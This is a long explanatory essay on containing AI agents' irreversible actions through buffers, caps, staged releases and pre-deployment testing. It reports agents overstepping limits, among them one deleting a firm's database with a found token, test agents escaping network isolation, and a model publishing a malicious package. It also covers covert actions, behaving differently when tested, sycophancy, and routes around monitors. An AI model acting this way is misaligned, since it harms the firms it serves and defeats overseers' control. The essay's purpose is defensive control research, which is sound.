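The second test shows why the choice matters for irreversible actions. In 500 trials, an agent tried to send a message that should not have gone out, for instance because a tool had failed or the agent had relied on outdated information. The messages went to a real mail and web server set up for the test.

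| Method | Invalid messages released, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards, as in a saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Two rival methods with custom code for email | 0 each |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message wrongly labelled | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking everything. The two rival methods matched this result but needed more code per tool (30 or 50 lines, compared with 17 for Atomix). Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the alternatives, so the comparison is between mechanisms rather than finished products.

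Atomix depends on correct labels. If a programmer marks an irreversible call as reversible, the adapter lets it through immediately. Atomix also relies on every call going through an adapter, and on the coordinating program not moving a frontier too early. If a task ends with two emails, Atomix has to send one before the other, and a failure in between leaves the second unsent.

A more basic limit is that the invalid messages came from five kinds of event: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a plan the agent had replaced, or a veto from a separate check. The wholesaler's agent had no failed calls when it quoted €85 to the wrong customer. Atomix would have sent that email too, unless somebody had added a check that blocked it. Mohammadi and colleagues provide a place to attach such a check just before the commit, but users must write the check themselves.

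One possible check uses the model's own confidence. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that keeps an update only after it passes several tests. One test compares the model's confidence in a choice with and without the evidence it has gathered. This may catch careless analysis, but a model that pays every invoice could be very confident that the €4,800 was due.

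### One check for the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what the check should cover. In its example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Reading logs and telling colleagues about a failure are both normal, so a guard that looked at each call separately would probably approve them all, and the key could end up in the message.

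Cordon therefore treats the whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent sees as the real files, and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce which others, so it can connect the message to the summary and the summary to the logs. At the end, it checks everything together against what the user wants, what the agent has permission to do and the firm's policy. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes to the real files and releases the messages; otherwise, it discards both.

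A shadow copy can also reveal what a command really does. In one test case, an agent ran a routine-looking helper command that also added data to a sensitive settings file for remote logins. The request did not mention this, but the change appeared in the copy. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside the agent's permitted folder, but Cordon stopped it because it would have deleted more files than the policy allowed.

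Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent committed the forbidden effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all of them, while existing kinds of defence, such as filters on outgoing text and rules for individual tools, stopped 14 in time and detected another five afterwards.

Chen and colleagues built the 45 workflows by combining nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk that show up only across several steps. They also wrote their own versions of the existing defences. The figure of 14 appears to be a total across nine defences, each tested on five cases, so it does not show how well a firm would do by using several together. A perfect score on tests designed around the system's own strengths is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it says little about how the system would handle attacks or mistakes outside those tests.

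A check that stopped everything would also score 45 out of 45, but Cordon did not noticeably interfere with harmless work on two sets of ordinary tasks. Agents scored 90 per cent with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it on part of τ-bench, and 100 per cent both with and without it on part of Terminal-Bench.

The recorded links between results may be harder to maintain in a busy office. A model reads its whole working record before each reply, and no outside program can tell for certain which parts influenced a sentence. If the software assumes that every part did, it could block every email written after the model reads a single secret early in the day. If it counts only obvious links, it may miss a secret that the model has paraphrased.

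Cordon also needs information on what each tool reads and changes. It either rejects tools that cannot provide this information, or lets them run and records that they were outside its protection. A firm that needs such a tool must therefore either do without it or give up part of the guarantee.

### When the next step needs an answer

Holding back a final email is easy because no later step depends on it. But suppose the wholesaler's agent emails the factory to ask whether forty chairs can arrive by Friday. If the email stays in the outbox, the factory never replies, and the agent can't decide whether to book a van.

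Atomix avoids the problem for reservations by letting them run immediately, since the agent needs a real confirmation number to continue. This works only for actions that somebody can cancel. For the email to the factory, the firm could split the task in two. It would check and release the question first, then hold the order and the van booking until the factory answered. This would require two checks instead of one, and the first would have to happen before anyone knew what the later steps would be.

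The agent can also guess the answer and continue provisionally. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this to speed up programming agents, which often wait minutes for a test to finish. One model predicts the agent's next action and another predicts what the action will return. The system runs predicted actions in private copies of the files. It accepts a result only if the main agent has requested the same action, the files the action read are still current, and the result came from a real run, not a prediction. Programming agents finished one set of 100 tasks 1.31 times as fast, and none of 4,010 audited checks accepted a wrong result.

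Using the same idea, the wholesaler's agent could prepare a van booking assuming the factory will say yes, and discard it if the answer is no. The agent would still have to send the question. Yu and colleagues hold irreversible calls until their turn and block network messages from predicted runs. A factory manager's reply is also harder to predict than a software test result, and she may make an offer the agent had not considered.

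### When the agent thinks its email has gone

Holding an email can also mislead the agent that wrote it. In Miclchen's example, an agent believes its first email has arrived and writes a follow-up referring to it. If the reviewer approves only the follow-up, the recipient gets a message about an email she has never seen.

The software can tell the agent that the email is waiting, as Atomix does with its "queued" reply. The agent then has to plan for both approval and rejection, and may try again by another route. Alternatively, the software can let the agent continue in a simulation where the email has been sent. This keeps the agent's work simple, but if a reviewer rejects the email, everything the agent did on the assumption that it was sent is wrong.

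Recording which actions depend on which would limit the damage in either case. If a follow-up depends on the first email, the software can show the two together and automatically remove the follow-up if the first is rejected. However, a single rejection wastes more work when the agent has based more actions on the unsent email.

Waiting also makes it more likely that the world will change before the agent's action takes effect. Suppose colleagues edit the wholesaler's price list once every four working hours on average, at random times. If the agent's change waits for an hour, the chance that nobody else has edited the list is 78 per cent. If it waits for two eight-hour days, the chance is under 2 per cent, and somebody will almost certainly have to reconcile the changes or start again. A long hold therefore suits a payment to a single supplier much better than a change to a document that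 everyone uses.

### Routes around the buffer

A buffer protects only the channels where it is installed. Holding back calls to approved tools would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent found a token and used it to send the deletion request directly to Railway.

The usual solution is to close every channel by default and open only those that lead through the buffer. Commands that an agent runs under Cordon normally have no network access. If a tool needs the network, Cordon sends the traffic through a local program that allows connections only to listed addresses. The firm can also keep passwords and tokens in this program so that the agent never sees them. With this setup, the PocketOS agent would have found no usable token, and its request would have been blocked.

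Closing every channel is difficult. OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 were supposed to have no internet access but found a way out. Allowed channels can also carry more than their owner intended. Most designs let an agent read without approval, since reading seems to change nothing, but a web search sends the search terms to another company. Miclchen points out that the terms alone could reveal what a firm is planning. An agent could also put a customer's details into the address of a web page it requests, and the page's owner would receive them without their passing through an outbox.

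A firm therefore learns more by asking which machines an agent can reach than by counting how many tools have adapters. An agent with ten buffered tools and an open internet connection still has at least one unbuffered tool, the connection itself.

### How much can people review?

Miclchen proposes a scheme much like Waghmare and Sufi's, but with three levels instead of five. At the middle level, drafts, calendar entries and internal messages wait in a queue for review. In one example, an agent spends an hour on recruitment and leaves 17 actions in the queue, including eight replies to candidates. Miclchen estimates that a person could review them in three to five minutes, which is 11 to 18 seconds per action.

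This is an estimate that assumes a quick look is enough. A reviewer can see in 15 seconds that an email is polite and has the right name at the top. She would probably not discover that the firm had promised the discount to somebody else, because nothing in the email shows it. The disputed invoice would have looked equally ordinary in a payment queue.

People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. That could mean that users weren't paying attention, or that most requests were harmless. If one request in 50 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100, so it is hard to tell them apart by their approval rates. To measure attention, a firm could occasionally insert a request that a careful reviewer ought to refuse.

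Anthropic's study of agent autonomy suggests that many people eventually stop reviewing each action. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it to some extent, but interrupting would not have saved a database that was deleted by a single request.

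Cordon requested approval 36 to 45 times over its 45 risky workflows, or up to once per task. The average task took less than six seconds longer than without Cordon, but the "reviewer" in these tests followed a fixed policy, such as approving everything. A person who read the requests would need more time.

Reviewers would have more time for each request if they received fewer. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day would produce 80 for review, which would take an hour and 20 minutes at a minute each. If the firm instead reviewed every call that changed anything, and one call in ten did, the review would take nearly 17 hours. The saving depends on correct labels, since a reviewer never sees an irreversible call that somebody has labelled harmless.

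A second AI model could review the queue much faster than a person, but it might share the first model's faults, particularly if the developer built both from the same pre-trained model. A firm can reduce this risk by using a second model from a different developer and sending only the doubtful cases to a person.

A hold is of little use if nobody checks what is in it. If a wrong payment waits two days in a queue nobody opens, the hold only delays the error. The DAO's waiting period helped only because many people were watching the ledger.

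### Asking the model to pause

AI developers also try to get models to pause on their own. Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that sets out how Claude should think and behave, calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, on the grounds that this is usually when stopping for a person's confirmation is most worth the delay. Because waiting can waste a lot of time on long tasks, it also encourages Claude to find ways to keep working, for instance by making choices that are easy to reverse. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's equivalent document, likewise asks models to limit side effects and to check with the user when a mistake would have serious consequences.

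A clear advantage of written instructions over a buffer is that nobody has to list every tool in advance. A model that has learned to be careful can recognise that an unfamiliar command will delete a customer's records. It can also tell an email about opening hours from one that reveals a confidential price, whereas an adapter that labels both as "email" has to hold both or neither. A model that asks only when it matters also sends its reviewer fewer requests.

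But the instruction works only if the model follows it. Three months after Anthropic published the constitution, a Claude model deleted PocketOS's database without asking anyone. A firm therefore cannot treat the instruction as a guarantee. This one case does not show how often such instructions fail, because cases where an agent stops to ask are rarely reported.

The difference matters more when the model is misaligned. The wholesaler's agent tended to settle anything that looked unsettled, and the same habit could lead it to treat a payment as too routine to ask about. A model with worse aims might carry on even if it recognized that it should pause. A buffer outside the model would hold the payment in both cases, provided the model had no other way to send it.

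The two methods can work together if the firm assumes that the instruction will sometimes fail. The model's caution reduces the number of bad requests that reach the queue, and the buffer stops every listed irreversible call, whether or not the model thinks it needs approval. The firm should not let the model label its own calls, since a model that misjudges an action would also decide that nobody needs to check it.

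## Limiting how much can be lost

Some actions are useful only if they take effect at once. Suppose the wholesaler's agent also answers customers in a live chat. Customers won't wait two days for a reply, and once they have read it, nobody can take it back. The firm can still cap what the agent can do, a method called bounding. If the agent may refund up to €20 each to at most fifty customers a day, its refunds can't total more than €1,000 a day.

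Software can enforce a cap just by counting. Unlike a buffer, a cap doesn't depend on a check that can tell a bad payment from a good one, so the limit is the same whether the agent is misaligned, careless or following a fraudster's instructions.

### Low-stakes decisions

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "low-stakes" for a setting in which it is acceptable for a developer to correct a model's mistakes after they happen. In such a setting, people care very little about any small number of the model's decisions and more about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

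His formal definition uses three quantities:

- ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the outcome, assuming that every later decision is a good one.
- *k* is the number of decisions the system takes before its developer can retrain it on what happened.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

The aim is for the system to do almost as well as an aligned one, with a total loss of at most some fixed multiple of ρ*k*√*T*, written O(ρ*k*√*T*).

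Suppose each decision can lose at most ρ = $200, and the system makes *k* = 500 decisions before anyone can correct it. The most it can lose before the first correction is then ρ*k* = $100,000. Discovering an error later increases *k* and therefore raises this maximum.

Over a longer period the total can be much higher. But √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls. With the unknown multiple set to 1, the example gives these figures:

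| Decisions (*T*) | Loss if every decision goes as badly as possible (ρ*T*) | Christiano's limit (ρ*k*√*T*) | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2 million | $10 million | $1,000 |
| 250,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $200 |
| 25 million | $5 billion | $500 million | $20 |

For the first 250,000 decisions, the limit on losses is no lower than the loss if every decision went as badly as possible. At 500 decisions a week, the firm would take almost ten years to reach this break-even point. If it can correct the system ten times as often, *k* falls to 50 and the break-even point falls to 2,500 decisions, which takes five weeks. Making each decision smaller reduces the possible loss but doesn't change the break-even point. These are upper limits, and a reasonably good system would lose far less.

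The limit applies to the sum of the differences between each decision and the one an aligned system would have made. Results from online learning, the study of systems that keep learning while in use, limit how large this sum can become. The proof requires the training loss to be convex, which roughly means it has a single valley, so small improvements lead to the lowest point. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for them anyway, but his reasons are informal.

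The argument also requires correct feedback. If the wholesaler records every promptly paid invoice as a success, retraining will teach the agent to keep paying disputed ones, no matter how often it is repeated. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the true value of each decision, partly because some consequences take years to appear. The setting also has to prevent AI systems from quickly corrupting their own training or taking control of resources.

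Even if all this holds, he warns, harm can build up in many small steps that people do not understand. Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent change any price by up to 1 per cent a week, and the agent cuts the price of the €110 chair by half a per cent every week. Each cut is within the cap, but after a year the chair costs just under €85. A second cap, measured from last year's price, would stop this drift. Such a cap is harder to write for a change nobody has thought to measure, such as a gradual decline in how honestly the agent describes the chairs.

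The definition concerns the setting, not the model's aims, so a firm can sometimes make its own setting low-stakes without knowing much about the model. But capping each payment at $200 doesn't guarantee that ρ is $200, because ρ also includes knock-on costs, such as the rent missed by the customer who was charged twice.

### Caps on money, speed and reach

A limit of €1,000 per payment would have blocked the €4,800 transfer, but the agent could still have paid the invoice in five payments of €960. A daily limit of €1,000 would have allowed only one of those payments a day, but if nobody noticed the problem for twelve weeks, the agent could still misspend €84,000.

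The firm could instead give the agent a budget of €1,000 that refills only after an employee has reviewed the earlier payments. Unreviewed payments can then never exceed €1,000, no matter how late the review is. The drawback is that if the reviewer is on holiday, the agent has to stop making payments once it has spent the budget.

A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given time. If the agent that deleted some 48,000 files in 103 seconds had been limited to ten deletions a minute, a developer who stopped it after the same 103 seconds would have had about 17 files to restore.

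Narrow permissions limit what an agent can access. If the token at PocketOS had allowed only changes to web addresses, Railway would have refused the request to delete the database. It is much easier for a firm to list everything a token can change than everything a model might try to do with it.

US stockbrokers already have to use caps like these. Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to firms that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must reject an order before it reaches the market in any of these cases:

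- It would take a customer or the broker over a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Its price or size is outside an appropriate range, either by itself or together with other orders over a short period.
- It appears to duplicate another order.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them. Rejecting orders in advance matters because an exchange will cancel a completed trade only in narrow circumstances.

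The rule was already in force when Knight Capital suffered its losses, so a legal duty to have caps doesn't ensure that they work. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists firms' failings in *Market Access Rule*. These include setting unreasonable limits and relying on another company's controls without understanding them. A firm that trusts the spending limit built into an agent product may be making the second mistake. It should at least find out whether the limit applies to each payment, each agent or the whole account.

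### Gradual release

A developer can also limit how many people or machines a faulty version reaches by releasing a new version to a small group first, often called a canary. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the developer extends the release to larger groups in turn.

Releasing a model to a small group first works best for catching faults that are frequent and obvious. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 during the trial period, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody in a first group of 1,000 users encounters it. The developer would need about 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of it appearing at least once. Somebody would still have to recognise it as a fault, which did not happen in OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

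The trial also has to last longer than it takes to discover the fault. A week is plenty of time to catch a program that crashes, but too short to catch an agent that pays disputed invoices if the firm checks its accounts once a month.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Its program, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows and loads early when a computer starts. CrowdStrike released new program code in stages, but the faulty update was a small data file describing suspicious behaviour, a type of file the company sent to customers much more quickly.

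CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature added in February that was defined to take 21 inputs, when the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first few releases allowed any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

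CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The withdrawal protected every computer that came online afterwards. But Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, or about 109,000 for every minute the file was available. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

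Withdrawing the file did not restart the computers that had crashed. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. Staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. At 15 minutes per repair (an invented figure), repairing 8.5 million computers would take more than two million hours.

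CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of the company's Windows installations online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update. That figure includes installations that never crashed, so we can't tell from it how many of the 8.5 million that crashed were still out of use. Many customers took far longer to recover than the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to withdraw the file.

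CrowdStrike already released new program code gradually, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These safeguards did not protect customers in July because they did not cover the data files. An AI developer could leave the same gap by testing each new model on a few users but changing the system prompt for everyone at once.

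After the incident, CrowdStrike began releasing the data files in stages too. Each file now goes to a canary group and then to larger and larger "rings" of customers. The company waits and collects measurements before each expansion, and rolls the file back if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. Since the July file crashed computers soon after it arrived, even a small first ring would probably have revealed the fault. If that ring had contained one in a thousand of the affected machines, 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

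Waiting between rings delays protection for some customers. CrowdStrike had designed the data files to reach customers quickly because attackers also move quickly. With four rings and a four-hour wait between them, customers in the last ring get protection from a new attack twelve hours after those in the first. This delay may be acceptable for most updates, but it is harder to accept when an attack is already spreading.

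### Copies that fail together

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If a company with that many agents let each one spend $200 a day, a limit that looks modest for a single agent, together they could spend $6 million a day.

The chance of such a loss depends on whether the agents make mistakes independently. Suppose each agent wastes its whole budget on one day in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, about 30 agents fail on a typical day and more than 60 almost never do, so the daily loss stays around $6,000. If all the agents run the same model and react to the same trigger, the company may lose nothing on 999 days and $6 million on the next. The average daily loss is $6,000 in both cases, but in the second, several months without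 a loss wouldn't prove that the agents were safe.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment described in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents answered 50 forecasting questions. The errors of two agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

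A standard formula converts this correlation, *r*, into the number of independent forecasters that would be as informative as *N* correlated ones:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, *N*ₑ is about 1.4. With 30,000 agents it is about 1.5, so the extra copies barely increase it. However, the experiment measured forecasting errors, and harmful actions could be more or less correlated. *N*ₑ also describes how reliable an average is, not the largest possible loss.

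Using several different models helps, but only partly. In the forecasting experiment, the correlation between agents on different models was still 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same company and among larger models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so buying from several companies doesn't remove the problem.

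Shared errors also weaken voting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. When most of the programs are wrong in the same way, the vote can make the error look well supported. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt or unusual case could cause the same error in every agent at once.

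Combining different models with conventional programs may be safer than relying on one model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that use different methods to build a portfolio. If all the agents share a language model, its errors could make their different methods amount to "a single hidden bet". The agents reduce this risk by using conventional programs for the calculations, but the model still evaluates the results.

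The more direct solution is to cap total spending as well as each agent's spending. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes two ways brokers do this: they set small limits that add up to a reasonable total, or they count the total across accounts and systems before each trade. With 30,000 agents and a total limit of $60,000 a day, the first method would let each agent spend only $2 a day, which is too little to be useful. The second lets a few agents spend more while others spend nothing. Mint reports that all agent actions on Anthropic's systems already pass through a monitor before they run, and a similar checkpoint would be a natural place to keep this count.

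The counter has to reserve money before an agent spends it. Otherwise, two agents could both see that €300 remains and each pay €250, taking the total €200 over the limit. A shared budget also lets one faulty agent spend it all and stop the others from working, so the firm still needs a cap on each agent.

No single firm can limit the total loss across all the firms that use the same model. If 10,000 firms each limit their agents to €1,000 a day, one shared fault could cost them €10 million in a day. The model's developer usually can't count the firms' payments, but it can control how many firms receive a new version at first. If it starts with 1 per cent of them, a fault in that version can cost those firms at most €100,000 a day.

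### Disclosures have no natural limit

The harm from revealing a secret depends little on the length of the message. A cap of 1,000 characters a day would make an agent almost useless for correspondence, yet still leave room for sixty 16-character passwords. A single sentence could tell the supplier that the wholesaler's lawyer expects to lose in court. So nobody can reliably estimate ρ for an agent that knows important secrets. Christiano leaves such decisions outside the low-stakes setting and treats handling catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem.

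A size limit does help if the secret is large. Suppose a model's checkpoint is one terabyte and the developer's network lets out only one gigabyte a day. Copying the whole file out would take 1,000 days, provided the thief can't compress it much or find another route.

For small secrets, it is better to limit what the agent can read. The wholesaler could mark each invoice as "disputed" or "not disputed" and keep the lawyer's letters where the agent cannot read them. The agent could then avoid paying disputed invoices without being able to reveal the lawyer's opinion.

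The chat agent cannot work without customer records, but the firm can let it open only the record of the customer it is talking to. With forty conversations a day, it could then leak at most forty addresses in a day instead of all 600. This limits how many people a leak affects but not how badly it harms each of them. A customer hiding from a violent former partner could still be killed if her address leaked.

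### The cost of caps

Suppose the wholesaler receives 100 invoices a week, 90 for €200 and ten for €3,000. If the agent may pay no more than €1,000 per invoice, a clerk has to handle the ten large ones. At six minutes each, this takes an hour a week, which seems reasonable for preventing the agent's largest mistakes.

A total limit of €1,000 a day takes up much more of the clerk's time. About eighteen small invoices arrive each day, and the agent can pay only five of them. The clerk has to deal with another 65 a week, which takes six and a half hours. To avoid this, the firm has to raise the daily limit to at least €3,600. A limit high enough to allow all normal work can prevent unusually high spending, but an agent with bad aims can still send a full day's ordinary spending on small invoices to the wrong people.

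Busy periods make this worse, because staff will want a higher limit in December and may forget to lower it in January. FINRA lists a clear procedure for changing limits, whether for a day or permanently, among the effective practices it has seen at brokers.

Caps can also delay the correction of mistakes. If the chat agent finds that it has overcharged sixty customers by €15 each, a limit of fifty refunds a day means ten of them must wait until the next day. The firm could exempt corrections from the limit, but a faulty agent might then describe any payment as a correction. FINRA lists excluding certain types of order from price checks as a failing. A safer exemption would allow the agent to return only money that the firm's ledger shows the customer has paid, since ordinary software can verify this without relying on the agent's description.

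## Whether misalignment can be ruled out before effects are released

Caps limit how much an agent can cost a firm, and buffers delay its actions, but the wholesaler can't keep a clerk checking every payment forever. Once she has checked 300 and found nothing wrong, whether the 301st can go out unchecked depends on how well a clean record predicts later payments and whether a longer record is worth the delay.

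### Three million clean trials

Suppose the agent makes a bad payment with probability *f*, independently each time. The chance that *n* payments include no bad one is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how high *f* could be before such a clean record became surprising, and by convention they draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small *f*,

*f* ≈ ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

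After 300 payments without an error, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent gets fewer than one payment in 100 wrong. To claim fewer than one in a million with the same confidence, it needs three million payments without an error, which would take about 577 years at 100 invoices a week.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces the bound to work from 1934 and 1983. It also cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 warning that demonstrating a very small failure rate takes a very large number of trials. Engineers often settle for much less. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The formula above requires 22, so the argument presumably relies on some further knowledge of the equipment.

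A model's developer can collect trials much faster than one wholesaler can. With 10,000 such firms, it can count three million payments in three weeks, provided every firm checks its payments and reports the bad ones. But the count starts again whenever the developer changes the model, because a different model made the earlier payments.

### Faults too rare to find

Some faults are so rare that passing every test hardly changes what a developer should believe. Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 trials and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has a fault that appears once in ten million uses. A model with the fault would pass all the trials 99 per cent of the time, so a clean result should lower the developer's estimate only from 5 per cent to 4.95 per cent.

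*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states a theorem that, for any fixed scoring rule and any maximum number of roughly independent trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. A stricter scoring rule can help because it also counts borderline answers as failures, which gives evaluators more failures to study. If the failure rate is still too low, the paper recommends demanding other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

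Testers can also search where they expect the fault to be. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can go wrong only on disputed invoices, and one invoice in a thousand is disputed. A rate of one bad payment per million invoices is then one per thousand disputed invoices, so the firm could support its claim by testing 3,000 disputed invoices instead of three million invoices of all kinds. But it would have to know that undisputed invoices are safe. A tester would not have guessed that a woman's name in a prompt would make the student models in *Beyond Owls* answer in French. According to the red-teaming paper, the most important open question about its theorems is how far such targeted searching can go.

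A developer that expects to find some failures needs a different rule for when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the results so far to put an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a failure nobody has yet seen. Testing stops when this bound falls below a chosen threshold, and the method limits the probability of stopping too soon. Its simplest form assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

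The 3/*n* bound depends on the same assumption. It applies to next month's invoices only if they resemble this month's and the agent handles them the same way.

### Telling a test from real use

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on models they had trained to avoid covert actions, such as hiding from the user that they had broken a rule. Reasoning that explicitly mentioned a test tended to reduce covert actions, and suppressing such reasoning tended to increase them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes from such evidence that a model can appear safer partly because it recognises the test.

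Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for whether models can recognise evaluations, points out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model can also wrongly believe that its actions have no consequences, as when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry during what it believed was an exercise.

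Several studies have looked in models' internal signals for the ability to tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the signals of each of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. All six classifiers scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the separation was real but could be far from complete. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context to recognize tests. If so, rewriting a test to look less like an exam will probably help less as models grow.

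Not every model necessarily behaves better when tested, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour in response. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, treats recognition and behaviour change as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

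Developers can at least compare how a model behaves in tests and in real use. The developer of the model Beam used another AI model to look for replies in which Beam said it was being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates of such replies in safety tests and real use, except in tests that tried to talk Beam out of its safeguards. The report adds that a model's silence about being tested is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

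### A held email gets no reply

The wholesaler could avoid artificial tests by giving the agent real invoices and holding the payments in a buffer. The trials would then closely resemble real use, at least until the agent sees in the software that its payments are being held.

Some faults show only in an action's consequences, so a reviewer can't detect them while the action is on hold. A clerk can check a queued payment against the firm's records, but can't tell from a queued email how the customer will take it. GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, became clear only once the public was using it. A firm that holds every action learns only what a reviewer can judge from the request. To learn more, it has to release some effects, including some it may be unable to undo.

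Even then the evidence arrives slowly. If only a share *q* of bad payments has come to light by the time the firm counts them, the firm sees failures at a rate of *fq*, and the upper bound on *f* becomes

3/(*nq*).

After 3,000 payments with no complaints, the bound on the error rate is 0.1 per cent if every error surfaces immediately, but 1 per cent if only one error in ten would have surfaced by now. The firm can improve the second figure by waiting for suppliers' statements to arrive, without sending any new payments.

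### Multiplying two safeguards

A firm may not need proof that the model is sound if its safeguards stop enough of the harm. Miclchen starts from a simple estimate of the remaining risk:

risk = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*),

where *p* is the share of bad actions that a check catches and *r* is the share of actions that someone can reverse. A bad action does lasting harm only if the check misses it and nobody can reverse it. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.99, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent of bad actions.

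Miclchen doubts this result because the actions that are hardest to catch may also be the hardest to reverse. Leaking a secret, for example, is hard to catch and hard to reverse. An agent that meant harm would also have no reason to waste its one chance on an action that somebody could undo. The table shows how much the answer can change while the check still catches 90 per cent of all bad actions.

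| Bad actions | Share that the check misses and nobody can reverse |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent are irreversible, and the check misses these as often as any others | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 per cent are irreversible, and the check misses all of these | 1 per cent |
| All are irreversible | 10 per cent |

The last row matters because it is easy to measure *r* on the wrong actions, such as the calls in Anthropic's sample, most of which were presumably harmless.

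The two shares are also linked when nobody intends harm. A bad action that the check misses takes longer to discover, and by then it may be too late to reverse, so missed actions will tend to be less reversible than other bad actions.

Testing each safeguard separately does not remove the problem. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 trials on its own and the program that checks it passes another 3,000. Each then has a failure rate below about one in 1,000. Multiplying these to get a joint failure rate below one in a million assumes that the failures are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound from 2020 that does not need this assumption. For a system that fails only when every part fails, the bound is about 3 divided by the total number of tests on the parts. Here that is 3/6,000, or one in 2,000, which is no better than testing the two together 6,000 times.

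Making more actions reversible may still help, because it leaves a harmful agent fewer options and lets the monitor concentrate on those that remain. Miclchen thinks researchers should demonstrate this benefit. They could instruct an agent to cause harm, then compare its success rates under monitoring alone, reversibility alone, and both together.

### The value of waiting

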